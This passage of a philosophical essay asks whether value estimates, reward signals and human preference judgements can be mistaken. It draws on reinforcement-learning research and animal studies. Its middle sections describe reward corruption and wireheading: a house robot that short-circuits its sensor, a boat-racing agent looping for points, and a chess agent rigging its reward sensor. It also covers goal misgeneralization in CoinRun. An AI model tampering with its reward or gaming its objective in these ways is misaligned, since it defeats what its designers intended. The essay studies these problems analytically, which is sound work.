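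The theorist could instead identify the agent's wants with its value estimates, since those guide its choices. The figure of 0.65 would then be how much the agent wants to hear the sound. It would also be a false prediction of reward, so the agent would be wrong about the reward it will get but not about what it wants.

### Why estimates go wrong

The simplest cause of error is too little experience, and learning from one's own predictions can make the error worse. If a light comes before the sound, the estimate for the light doesn't change on the first trial, because the agent still rates the sound at 0. After 10 trials without discounting, the agent rates the sound at 0.65 and the light at 0.26, though both are worth 1. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that this kind of learning uses data inefficiently because it relies on estimates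 that may be wrong.

More experience doesn't always correct an agent's value estimates. An agent playing a video game can't store a separate value for every possible screen, so it fits a function with a limited number of adjustable parameters. If that function always gives two levers the same value, but one is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent meets them equally often, it will rate both at about 0.5 however long it trains.

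How much an error in a value estimate matters depends on how it changes the ranking of the agent's options. An agent that overrates every option by 100 still makes the right choices. But *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* points out that an agent can choose badly even when its errors are very small. A tiny error can reverse the order of two close options, and an agent that makes the wrong choice at every step can lose a lot over a long run.

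The optimiser's curse affects these agents too. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the value of each action in each state. It updates an estimate towards the reward it receives plus the discounted estimate for the best-looking action in the next state. As *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) points out, that action may look best only because its estimate is too high.

For example, if two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise. It therefore averages 0.5. This overestimate then becomes part of the target for earlier states. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes how such errors spread and accumulate.

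Learned value estimates can be too high even when rewards aren't noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) demonstrates this with perfectly accurate data, where the only errors came from fitting curves between the sampled points. The highest of 10 estimates was still often above the true value.

Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy, Double Q-learning, in 2010. The agent learns two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. If the two sets have independent errors, the second estimate in the example averages 0, which is the correct value. When the actions differ in value, the agent will sometimes pick a worse one, so the method tends to underestimate the best action slightly. Double DQN, a version for neural networks, takes the second estimate from an older copy of the same network, which is likely to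 share some of its errors. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Double DQN removes only part of the overestimation bias.

These remedies bring the agent's estimates closer to the return they were already supposed to predict, without changing its rewards. It wasn't clear that any such standard existed for the engineer's second thoughts.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also learn accurate estimates that become inaccurate in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the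 obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This agent had two learned parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated value. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

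The critic was wrong about the return, since reaching a wall without a coin earns no reward. What the agent wanted is less clear. If it wanted whatever earns reward, it wanted the coin and misjudged how to get it. But the critic's ratings suggest that the agent wanted to be at the wall, and its behaviour suggests that it wanted to go right. Rohin Shah would presumably say, as he did of the system that made quartz, that the agent wasn't wrong about what it wanted. That can be true even though the critic's prediction was false.

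Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the return doesn't always provide a standard of error. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to get there. Nothing in training determined whether the reward was for being yellow or for being a line, much as sums with small numbers didn't determine whether someone meant "plus" or "quus". The agent's choice was a mistake if the designers decide that lines earn the reward, but not if they decide that gems do.

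More varied training largely solved the problem with the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. When Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it could then handle coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an ordinary agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, but the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent using a new method called ACE did better. It continued learning in the test levels without any information about reward, and then pursued the coin.

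Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, thinks people are clearer examples of this than video games. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. On Byrnes's account, the brain's reward function would reward taking the drug, but the learned value function rates taking it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some addicts take medicines such as naltrexone, which Byrnes compares to editing their own reward function.

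If the return set the standard for wants, anyone who refused a drug that would bring more total reward would be mistaken about what they wanted. Few of us would say that. Refusal often reflects an accurate prediction that addiction would lower the return by bringing misery later, but people would probably refuse even if they expected the drug to bring more reward overall. So a value estimate can be wrong as a prediction of reward without being wrong about what the person wants, unless we also assume that people want whatever their brains reward.

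### Rats that ran to the salt

Animals can sometimes avoid the error that the agent made when its food became worthless. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber with levers that came out of the wall, each with its own sound. One lever was followed by a squirt of water into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. Another was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

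After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic the effects of a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the injections hadn't simply made them keener on levers. They didn't taste the salty water again until later that day, and this time they reacted as though they liked it. Once their salt levels were back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted such salty water in the meantime.

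A stored estimate would have kept the rats away from the lever. If the salty water gives a reward of −1 and α is 0.1, then *V* for the lever is about −0.99 after 50 trials. This estimate changes only in response to what follows the lever, and when the salt-deprived rats first saw the lever, nothing had yet followed it. Further trials without liquid would have moved the estimate towards 0, reaching about −0.35 after 10, but could never have made it positive. Storing a separate estimate for "the lever when short of salt" would not help either. The rats had no experience of that situation, so they could only have borrowed the estimate from situations they knew, in which the lever's value was negative.

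Dayan and Berridge argue that remembering outcomes isn't enough either. An animal with a model of its surroundings could predict salt from the lever and then recall how good salt is. But these rats had only unpleasant memories of such intense saltiness. They had to use the expected taste and the current state of their bodies to work out a new score for the same forecast.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* represents this reversal by adding log κ to the learned value of the reward, where κ depends on the state of the animal's brain. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the rating equals the learned value. If the learned value is −1 and κ rises to 20, the new rating is about +2. The equation describes the reversal more than it explains it, because κ has to rise for salt and not for sugar, and the equation doesn't show how the brain matches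 the need to the right taste.

The result fits with other evidence. In earlier studies, rats short of salt for the first time drank bitter or sour liquids that had once been mixed with salt, even when the liquids no longer contained any. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons but sharply increased it when the rats lacked salt.

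But rats don't always adjust so well. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes contrasts these results with experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters tested the rats thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more. The others seemed not to know that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat.

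Byrnes suggests that when a taste is only seconds away, the expectation of it reaches innate circuits that take the body's needs into account, whereas evaluations of more distant outcomes depend on estimates learned from experience. He offers this as his own framework without trying to refute its rivals, but one of Balleine's findings supports it. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but didn't go to the food tray.

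The full rats are good candidates for animals whose evaluators are wrong. A detective theorist can say that they didn't want food and that an outdated estimate made them press the lever as if they did. A constitutive theorist has to say either that they wanted to press the lever but not to eat, or that they wanted food until they got close to it. Both accounts are possible, but they leave out the most natural explanation, that pressing the lever used to get the rats something they wanted.

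The salt-deprived rats create a different problem for the constitutive theorist. If she identifies wants with stored estimates, she has to say that the rats wanted to avoid the lever as they ran towards it. She would do better to identify wants with the rating the brain computes at the time, which uses stored estimates as only one input. A stored estimate can then be out of date without the want being mistaken.

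### Acting without ratings

All this assumes that brains rate their options. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains usually do. By "value" they mean a thing's worth on a single scale that could also measure anything else. They think people often choose without such a scale, for example by comparing flats on price and then, if that doesn't decide it, on size. They propose that brains often learn directly which actions to take.

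In one example, four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns actions directly might end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third. No other choice would get it more juice. But if we read the weights as ratings, they are badly wrong, since the fourth action is as good as the third and the second is better than the first. It makes more sense to read them as tendencies to act, which aren't estimates of juice and so can't be inaccurate.

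Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes gave rewards, and separately between two that sometimes gave punishments. Later they had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to take the punishing option, although it was clearly worth less. We would expect this if they had learned "choose this one" and "don't choose that one" instead of how much each option was worth. Alternatively, they might have learned each option's value only relative to the other in its pair, which would be a kind of rating.

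Hayden and Niv's argument allows for some value estimates. They say it concerns the worth of a single item, not the expected sum of future rewards. One of the systems they favour has an actor and a critic. The critic learns to predict reward from each state, so it can be wrong in the same way as the critic in CoinRun.

Policy-gradient methods can do without a stored critic. The agent tries some actions, observes the return that follows each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that even these methods aren't free of value. In the simplest version, the agent changes its policy in the direction

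*Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)*

where *π(aₜ | sₜ)* is the probability of the action it took at time *t*, and *Rₜ* is the return that followed. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to make that action more likely, and a higher return makes the adjustment larger. If the agent used only the immediate reward, it would generally learn a worse policy. It would never learn to grind coffee beans, for instance, because the reward comes later. Fox and Loewenstein suggest that researchers may have overlooked this because many experiments use tasks in which each choice leads straight to its reward, so that reward and value are the same.

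This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to remove value from theories of learning, but it is weaker evidence for an evaluator that could be wrong. The agent discards *Rₜ* after using it to adjust its policy. An unusually lucky return can mislead the agent, but after training it has no stored prediction of reward to check against the facts. If the engineer's brain worked like this, she might choose a job that brought her less reward than the alternative without having rated either job wrongly.

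Fox and Loewenstein also point out that the standard definition of value assumes, among other things, that an agent discounts the future at a constant rate and is indifferent to risk. The designers of an artificial agent can make these assumptions true by choosing what it maximises, but research on people and animals has challenged them. Where they fail, value in the standard sense doesn't exist. So even if the engineer's brain stores estimates, there may be no expected return of this kind for them to get wrong.

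## Whether a reward signal can be wrong

A value estimate is wrong if it differs from the expected return, and the return is a sum of rewards. If rewards could be wrong too, an agent might predict them perfectly and still misjudge what it wants.

In the textbook model of reinforcement learning, a reward signal can't be wrong. The signal corrects the agent's value estimates and also defines its success. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Nothing else counts as success for such an agent, so it has nothing to check its rewards against. This is the strong constitutive claim again, with reward in place of the evaluator's ranking.

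The agent's designers can still call the reward wrong, because it may not match what they wanted. Abel and colleagues add that some goals can't be expressed as a reward signal. Any reward function has to rank every pair of outcomes or treat them as equally good, but a person may find a walk on the beach and a breakfast too different to compare. If the engineer had no settled preference between her two jobs, any reward function we wrote for her would represent her as having one.

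### A true reward behind the observed one

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, build the designers' standard into the model. Each state *s* has a true reward, *T(s)*, which the agent can't see directly. It observes

*O(s) = Cₛ(T(s))*

where the corruption function *Cₛ* may change the true reward or leave it alone. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game circles a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score and losing every race. Random noise would average out over time, but the shower pays every time.

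A robot that wants true reward can't work out what to do without some assumption about how the rewards it observes can differ from the true ones. The table shows two worlds in which the robot observes the same rewards.

| | Baking cakes | Standing in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in the first world | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward in the second world | 0.2 | 1 |

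The robot has to behave the same way in both worlds because it can't tell them apart. Whatever it does, its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both. Everitt and colleagues use this pairing to prove that if any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss. They measure loss against an agent that knows which world it is in.

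Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't prevent large losses. Suppose 100 states might be corrupt, but at most two are. An agent that uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward can still lose 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1, because the state that looks best may be corrupt.

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about a state while it is in other states, for example from a person's careful assessment, from watching what people do, or from stories. If at most *q* states distort what the agent observes in them, it needs observations of the shower from more than 2*q* states, such as three when there is one bad state, since most of these observations must then be right.

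People do something similar when they ask in the morning whether last night's drinking was worth it. But the method assumes there is a true reward for the observations to converge on. The robot's designers supply one by wanting a clean house, but nobody has supplied one for the engineer.

### Reward as evidence

Suppose, even so, that things have a hidden worth to a person, θ, and that reward is an imperfect measure of it:

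*r = θ + ε*

If θ comes from a standard normal distribution and the noise, ε, has mean 0 and variance σ², the best estimate of θ after one reward is *r*/(1 + σ²). A reward of 2 gives an estimate of 1 if the noise variance is 1, and 0.2 if the variance is 9. In the textbook model there is no noise, so the estimate is 2.

Observing more rewards corrects for noise but not for a steady bias. Suppose a drug is worth 0 to someone but adds 5 to her reward whenever she takes it, with a noise variance of 1. If she doesn't know about the boost, her estimate of the drug's worth will average 2.5 after one dose and 4.5 after nine. If she knows about it, she can subtract 5 from each reward, and her estimate will average 0.

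Treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself stop an agent from cheating. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) imagine a chess-playing agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An ordinary agent, if clever enough, would rig its sensor to always report 1. Their agent instead uses rewards as evidence to learn a hidden utility function, which gives the true worth of each state, and tries to reach states of high worth.

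If this agent takes every reward at face value, it rigs the sensor just as the ordinary agent does. It concludes from a reward of 1 that its present state is worth 1, even when the reward comes from a rigged sensor. Its expected utility therefore equals its expected reward for every action.

Everitt and Hutter solve this by allowing only actions for which the agent's predicted rewards match its beliefs about worth. An agent with no idea whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss gives each result a probability of one third. But it is certain that rigging the sensor would bring a reward of 1, and this mismatch rules the action out. Rigging the sensor is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. Someone who looks in the fridge may learn that there is milk, but she shouldn't learn it just by deciding to look.

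This remedy requires the agent's beliefs about worth to agree with the rewards it would get if nobody had tampered with anything, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a related difficulty. People may send a reward because, for example, a clean house pleases them, but the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward. No observation can refute this, since every reward for a clean house is also a reward that somebody sent.

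Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that people treat their own rewards as evidence about what they call their "values". They note that people say things like "I thought I wanted X", which seems to express a belief about a want. A constitutive theorist can explain many such remarks as bad forecasts, but another of their examples is harder to explain this way.

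Someone eats a dish called escamoles for the first time and enjoys it, so she raises her estimate of how much she values it. Then she learns that escamoles are ant larvae. She feels disgusted and lowers her estimate. When she hears that they are healthy, she raises it again without receiving any new reward. Finally, she reflects that her automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth would have disgusted her whatever she valued. She partly restores her estimate, though she may still feel some disgust.

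The last step is ordinary causal reasoning. Suppose she begins with a 30% chance that the dish conflicts with her values and a 50% chance that she has an automatic aversion to it. The two are independent, and either alone would disgust her. Once she feels disgust, the probability of a conflict with her values rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 46%. If she then learns that she has the aversion, the probability falls back to 30%.

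The evidence view makes it easier to see why learning the cause of her disgust should make a difference, although a constitutive theorist can say that her wants simply changed four times. The example shows only that people can reason this way about their feelings, which an endorsement theorist could also accept. It doesn't establish that there is a hidden value for them to reason about.

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx develops the idea into a general theory. He begins with a puzzle about what reward could be in people. Reward has to be simple enough for innate signals to provide, but it should also be what people ultimately try to achieve. Signals from food, sex and injury meet the first requirement but not the second. If people ultimately sought those signals, scientists would care about the truth only as a means of triggering them, and the best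 life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them directly.

He therefore separates the two roles. Reward signals are evidence of "basic value", a hidden quantity that the mind represents and tries to maximise. He compares this with sight, where light on the retina changes someone's impression of how far away a tree is, but the impression is about the tree, not the light.

In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step, and the agent updates its beliefs about θ with every signal. Even a simple temporal-difference learner will eventually reach the right value estimates if the signal is correct on average about those basic values. In De Font-Reaulx's example of a signal that fails this condition, the hidden target is healthy eating, but the signal responds to sugar. The learner may then become very good at predicting sugar. A person could do better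 by reading that a doughnut has 600 calories and wanting it less, but only because she has evidence about health that doesn't come from its taste.

### What to make of a drug rush

In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a fault in a television. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, the viewer concludes that the television is faulty, not that half of what she was watching has turned into a blue square, because she knows that televisions fail this way. Likewise, someone who feels a drug rush should conclude that something is interfering with her rewards and leave her estimate of her values unchanged.

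According to Byrnes, whose explanation involves no hidden quantity, people refuse addictive drugs because their learned value function has departed from the reward. On Wentworth and Lorell's view, the refusal can be a correct judgement about what the person values.

Byrnes also objected in the comments that not everyone discounts the rush, since some people say they love the drug and think it's awesome. Byrnes thinks the difference lies in whether a person likes the thought of herself pursuing the drug. If she dislikes it, she comes to see the drug's pull as one of the "intrusions upon myself from the outside". So when she calls the rush bad data, she may be expressing a preference about what sort of person to be. Similarly, someone who takes an allergy pill may at first regard the tiredness as an outside force, and an hour later say that she just wants to sleep.

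The reply was that the theory already allows for this, because taking the drug and thinking of oneself as taking it produce different rewards, and a person can learn about her values from both. But that doesn't explain why she should trust one reward and discount the other. Someone brought up to be ashamed of all pleasure might do better to discount the shame. As with the robot, the rewards are consistent with either the rush or the shame being misleading.

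Wentworth and Lorell could make a better argument. If the drug acts directly on the brain's reward system, it would cause the rush whether it was good or bad for the person, so the rush isn't evidence either way. The pleasure of eating, by contrast, depends partly on whether the body needs food. This difference is a good reason to discount the rush, as long as she wants something other than the rush. If she wants the feeling itself, the rush is the best possible evidence that she is getting it.

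### Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx

De Font-Reaulx distinguished two interpretations of the reward signal in an exchange with Byrnes in the comments on *Reward Function Design*. On what he called the "constitutive" interpretation, the agent maximises the reward signal itself, while on the "evidential" interpretation, the signal is only a noisy observation of what the agent maximises, as in *r* = θ + ε. He thought the difference should affect behaviour. An agent that doubts its rewards has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it may later discover that it was wrong about what was valuable. It may also have no incentive to tamper with its rewards, because that would only add noise.

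The second claim needs qualifying, because the incentive to tamper disappears only if the agent knows that rewards it has rigged carry no information about the hidden quantity it is maximising. Everitt and Hutter's agent was also maximising a hidden quantity, and it still tampered until they restricted its actions.

Byrnes accepted neither interpretation. In his view, the reward function is whatever fills a certain slot in a learning algorithm, and how the trained agent relates to it is a question for computer science. He asked for an example of an algorithm for each interpretation. De Font-Reaulx offered temporal-difference learning as a constitutive one. De Font-Reaulx didn't know of a well-known algorithm that was clearly evidential, though he thought some Bayesian ones could be adapted. Everitt and Hutter's chess player comes close to being one, but they describe it only for an agent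 that takes a single action and receives a single reward.

Byrnes's caution that trained agents may be unaware of their reward function, or not care about it, fits Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and these needn't include a desire for reward. An agent rewarded for collecting coins might come to want coins, or to want to move right, without ever representing reward. Byrnes adds that, given unlimited time in a finite environment that they explore fully, most algorithms do produce an agent whose actions maximise reward. But even that agent could be maximising reward because it wants coins.

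If Turner is right, we can explain why someone refuses a drug without saying that she has seen through a false signal. She wants to keep her job and look after her children, and she can foresee that the drug would train her to want something else. On this view, the rush can't be wrong about her present wants because it doesn't represent them, but she is still wise to avoid it because it would change them.

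For designers, a reward would then be wrong if it trained the agent to want the wrong thing. The mistake would be the designers', not the agent's, as with Shah's quartz-making system.

### What makes the hidden quantity real?

If reward is evidence, we need to know what it is evidence of. Wentworth and Lorell answer with the example of an imaginary object, the "squirgle", that exists only as computer-generated pictures on a television. A viewer can still discover a scratch on the squirgle and predict that it will be there later. The squirgle counts as a thing because treating the pictures as views of one object makes them easier to predict and shorter to describe. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly summarizes her rewards. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people's rewards might not fit any such summary, in which case there would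 be no values to learn about.

Their account sensibly distinguishes changed wants from corrected beliefs. If pregnancy alters someone's rewards for years, her values have probably changed. If a man thinks he values power but finds himself squeamish about stepping on others to get it, and can tell that he would always have felt this way, he has learned something about values he already had. The account also deals well with the salt-deprived rats. If a single value, such as keeping the body in balance, summarises all the rats' rewards better than a switch from disvaluing salt to valuing it, then their values stayed the same.

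The account is less helpful with someone who has taken a drug every day for ten years. "She values the drug" and "the drug corrupts her reward signal" predict the same rewards, and neither description is obviously shorter. We had a similar difficulty deciding whether the engineer was adding up totals or counting advantages. A shorter description may be easier to use, but we need another reason to think it identifies what she wants.

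A commenter raised a different objection. Suppose someone's brain loses all its reward signals and she gets a device for programming new ones. She would probably restore her old excitement at solving problems, so her values would be determining her rewards and not the other way round. Wentworth and Lorell compared this to a company that loses its message database and rebuilds it from temporary copies. The database is still the normal source of truth, even though it was once rebuilt from the copies. The comparison works if her past rewards still determine what she values, but it is harder to apply if she programs a reward she has never had before and is glad she did.

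De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, whose mind tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. For de Font-Reaulx, whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate is a further question.

This avoids positing mysterious values in the world, but it leaves the theory without an account of error. The proof that an agent's estimates become correct assumes that θ has a true value. If nothing is holy, no signal can be right on average about how much holiness Kurt has achieved, except perhaps by always indicating none. So Kurt's psychology may explain why he treats his rewards as evidence, but it can't show that they are ever good evidence.

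Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, offer something more concrete. They note that nature doesn't award points as a video game does. An animal gets the taste of an apple and has to work out for itself how good that is. They suggest that the brain represents its current state and a desired state, and that reward is the reduction in the distance between them:

*reward = distance before − distance after*

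Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the desired state is √10, or about 3.16. One unit of water reduces the distance to √5, a reward of about 0.93, while one unit of food reduces it to 3, a reward of about 0.16. The same food would bring a much larger reward to a hungrier animal.

A reward of this kind can be wrong, because a brain can misjudge how far it is from the desired state. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. We could say that the sweetness falsely indicates progress towards being fed. But Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that animals sometimes consume things just because they like them. If that is the explanation here, nothing has misled the animals.

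They extend the theory to goals that people acquire, such as becoming a lawyer. A student with that goal may overestimate her progress, but the theory doesn't explain what would make the goal itself wrong. De Font-Reaulx objects that people seem to learn their ultimate goals, and that learning already requires something to aim at, which an ultimate goal was supposed to provide. As it stands, the theory is detective about reward and constitutive about goals. The engineer's evaluator could be wrong about whether the promotion brings her closer to her goal, but not about whether to pursue that goal.

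### Values in the questions people ask

All these accounts place a person's values in her rewards, or in something her rewards measure. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values also lie partly in how a person divides up her options. Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Her conscious thoughts, feelings and choices all fit a secular life. But she still plans her week around the Sabbath, and at lunchtime she asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might well eat something different. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life.

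The division of options doesn't always have this significance. If we build one robot to find its way through a hedge maze and another to trim the hedges, the first needs a floor plan and the second needs the heights of the hedges. We would choose each robot's representation of the maze to suit its reward, so the representation would reflect only what the robot was for. In people, the divisions also have other sources, including language. In one experiment that Aronowitz describes, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction. French, unlike German, tends to use a new verb at that point.

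Aronowitz's account treats some apparent errors as conflicts. For example, Hamza always picks whichever option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes but doesn't consider a visible coating, which he knows matters more for birds. On the usual view, Hamza values birds and has planned badly. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly overlooks what matters for birds, he is ambivalent about them. He could resolve the conflict either by paying attention to coatings or by caring less about birds.

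The experiment on language shows that people's divisions don't all come from reward. It doesn't show that the divisions are values, and nobody would conclude that French speakers care more about changes of direction. Masha's question about lunch could also be a habit. If a friend pointed it out and she happily stopped asking, it would be hard to say what she had still valued. If she felt she had lost something, Aronowitz's description would be much more convincing. But an ordinary detective theorist could then say that the feeling had revealed a want Masha didn't know she had.

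## What preference learning assumes about human judgements

Developers who want an AI system to do what people want can't observe those wants directly, so they usually ask people for judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two outputs from a system and say which is better. The developers use many such judgements to fit a reward model, a program that gives each output a score. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

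The fitting usually relies on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

*P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))*

Here *u(A)* is how much people want output A, and *P* is the probability that a judge picks A over B. If the two outputs have the same *u*, judges pick each half the time. If *u(A)* is 1 higher than *u(B)*, they pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every *u* would not change *P*.

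This formula separates what a judge wants from what they judge to be better, so a judge can pick B even though *u(A)* is higher. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, describe *u* as a hidden value "that we can't measure but only estimate". They attribute the noise in people's judgements partly to poor perception of the difference between two outputs, and partly to judges using different criteria or weighting them differently. Poor perception can lead to mistakes, but two people who disagree because they care about different things may both be right about what they want.

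Inverse reinforcement learning starts from people's actions instead. It often treats the probability of an action *a* as proportional to exp(*βu(a)*), where *u(a)* is how much the person wants to do *a* and *β* measures how reliably she picks the actions she wants more. If *β* is 0, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she almost always does what she wants most. This method also treats what a person wants as separate from what she does, so both methods are detective in form.

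Developers must also make an assumption about how a want produces a judgement. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate this with a car that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin it collects, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the car starts five moves from the goal, and a judge compares two clips of three moves each. In one, the car drives away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it drives straight towards the goal without reaching it, for a total of −3.

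The most common assumption is that judges compare the totals, so they should pick the coins about 88% of the time. Another is that they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. The car with the coins is now eight moves from the goal and can finish with at most 41 points, while the other car can still finish with 45, so under this assumption judges should pick the direct route about 98% of the time. A judge who picks the direct route has therefore made a mistake under the first assumption but not the second, though she wants the same things under both.

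### Seventy judgements out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people each compare A and B once, and 70 pick A. The best-fitting gap is the one for which the formula predicts 70%:

*u(A) − u(B) = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85*

It is tempting to conclude that people want A somewhat more and that 30 of them got it wrong. But the same gap fits if 70 people firmly prefer A, 30 firmly prefer B, and nobody made a mistake. It also fits if 40 people firmly prefer A and the other 60 have no preference and guess, since about half of those who guess will pick A. Asking everyone again could help to tell these groups apart:

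| Who the 100 people are | First answers for A | People who repeat their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy judges of one shared want | 70 | 58 |
| 70 who firmly prefer A, 30 who firmly prefer B | 70 | 100 |
| 40 who firmly prefer A, 60 who guess | 70 | 70 |

A noisy judge picks A both times with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and B both times with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so the two choices match with probability 0.58.

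The difference matters when choosing an output. If the people all want the same thing but judge it with some error, everyone should get A. If they have firm preferences, giving everyone A leaves 30 people with something they don't want. If 60 of them were guessing, giving everyone A pleases the other 40 and disappoints nobody.

Even the second round of answers isn't conclusive. If the 60 people who guessed remember their answers and repeat them, all 100 will appear to have had a firm preference from the start. If Baker is right about unsettled wants, some of the 60 may even have acquired a preference by answering.

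Comparisons among more than two outputs can show that the formula is wrong. Suppose a third of people rank three outputs A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three outputs the same *u* and predicts an even split for each pair, although everyone has a firm and consistent ranking.

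Even when the formula fits, it doesn't establish the detective view. A constitutive theorist can treat *u* as a summary of how people tend to choose. On this view, if someone would pick A on 70% of occasions, that tendency is her weak preference for A, and her choices of B are part of the preference, not misreadings of it. The formula makes the same predictions on either interpretation, so developers can use it without believing that people have wants separate from their judgements.

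### Evidence or standard

The formula treats judgements as evidence of *u*, but in training they become something closer to the standard of correctness. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with judgements they held back from training. If most judges favour long answers, a reward model that also favours them will pass. A detective theorist could say that the model has copied a bias, while someone who thinks that judgements determine what people want would say it has learned that people want long answers. Developers would train the model in the same way whichever view was right.

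Once the developers start training the system to get high scores, the reward model replaces the judges. An answer that scores highly counts as a success even if every judge would dislike it, unless the developers ask the judges again. The system is then in much the same position as Turner's evaluation-child, who wants high ratings from a model of his mother.

*Aligning to Illusions* shows that the usual check on a reward model, its agreement with human judgements, can reveal little about corruption in its training data. The researcher trained reward models on a standard set of human judgements after randomly reversing some of them. Reversing 10% lowered the models' agreement with human judgements by only 0.9 percentage points. In the smaller of the two models tested, agreement was still above 61% when 30% were reversed, but the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers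 had already halved when about 16% were reversed. In the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

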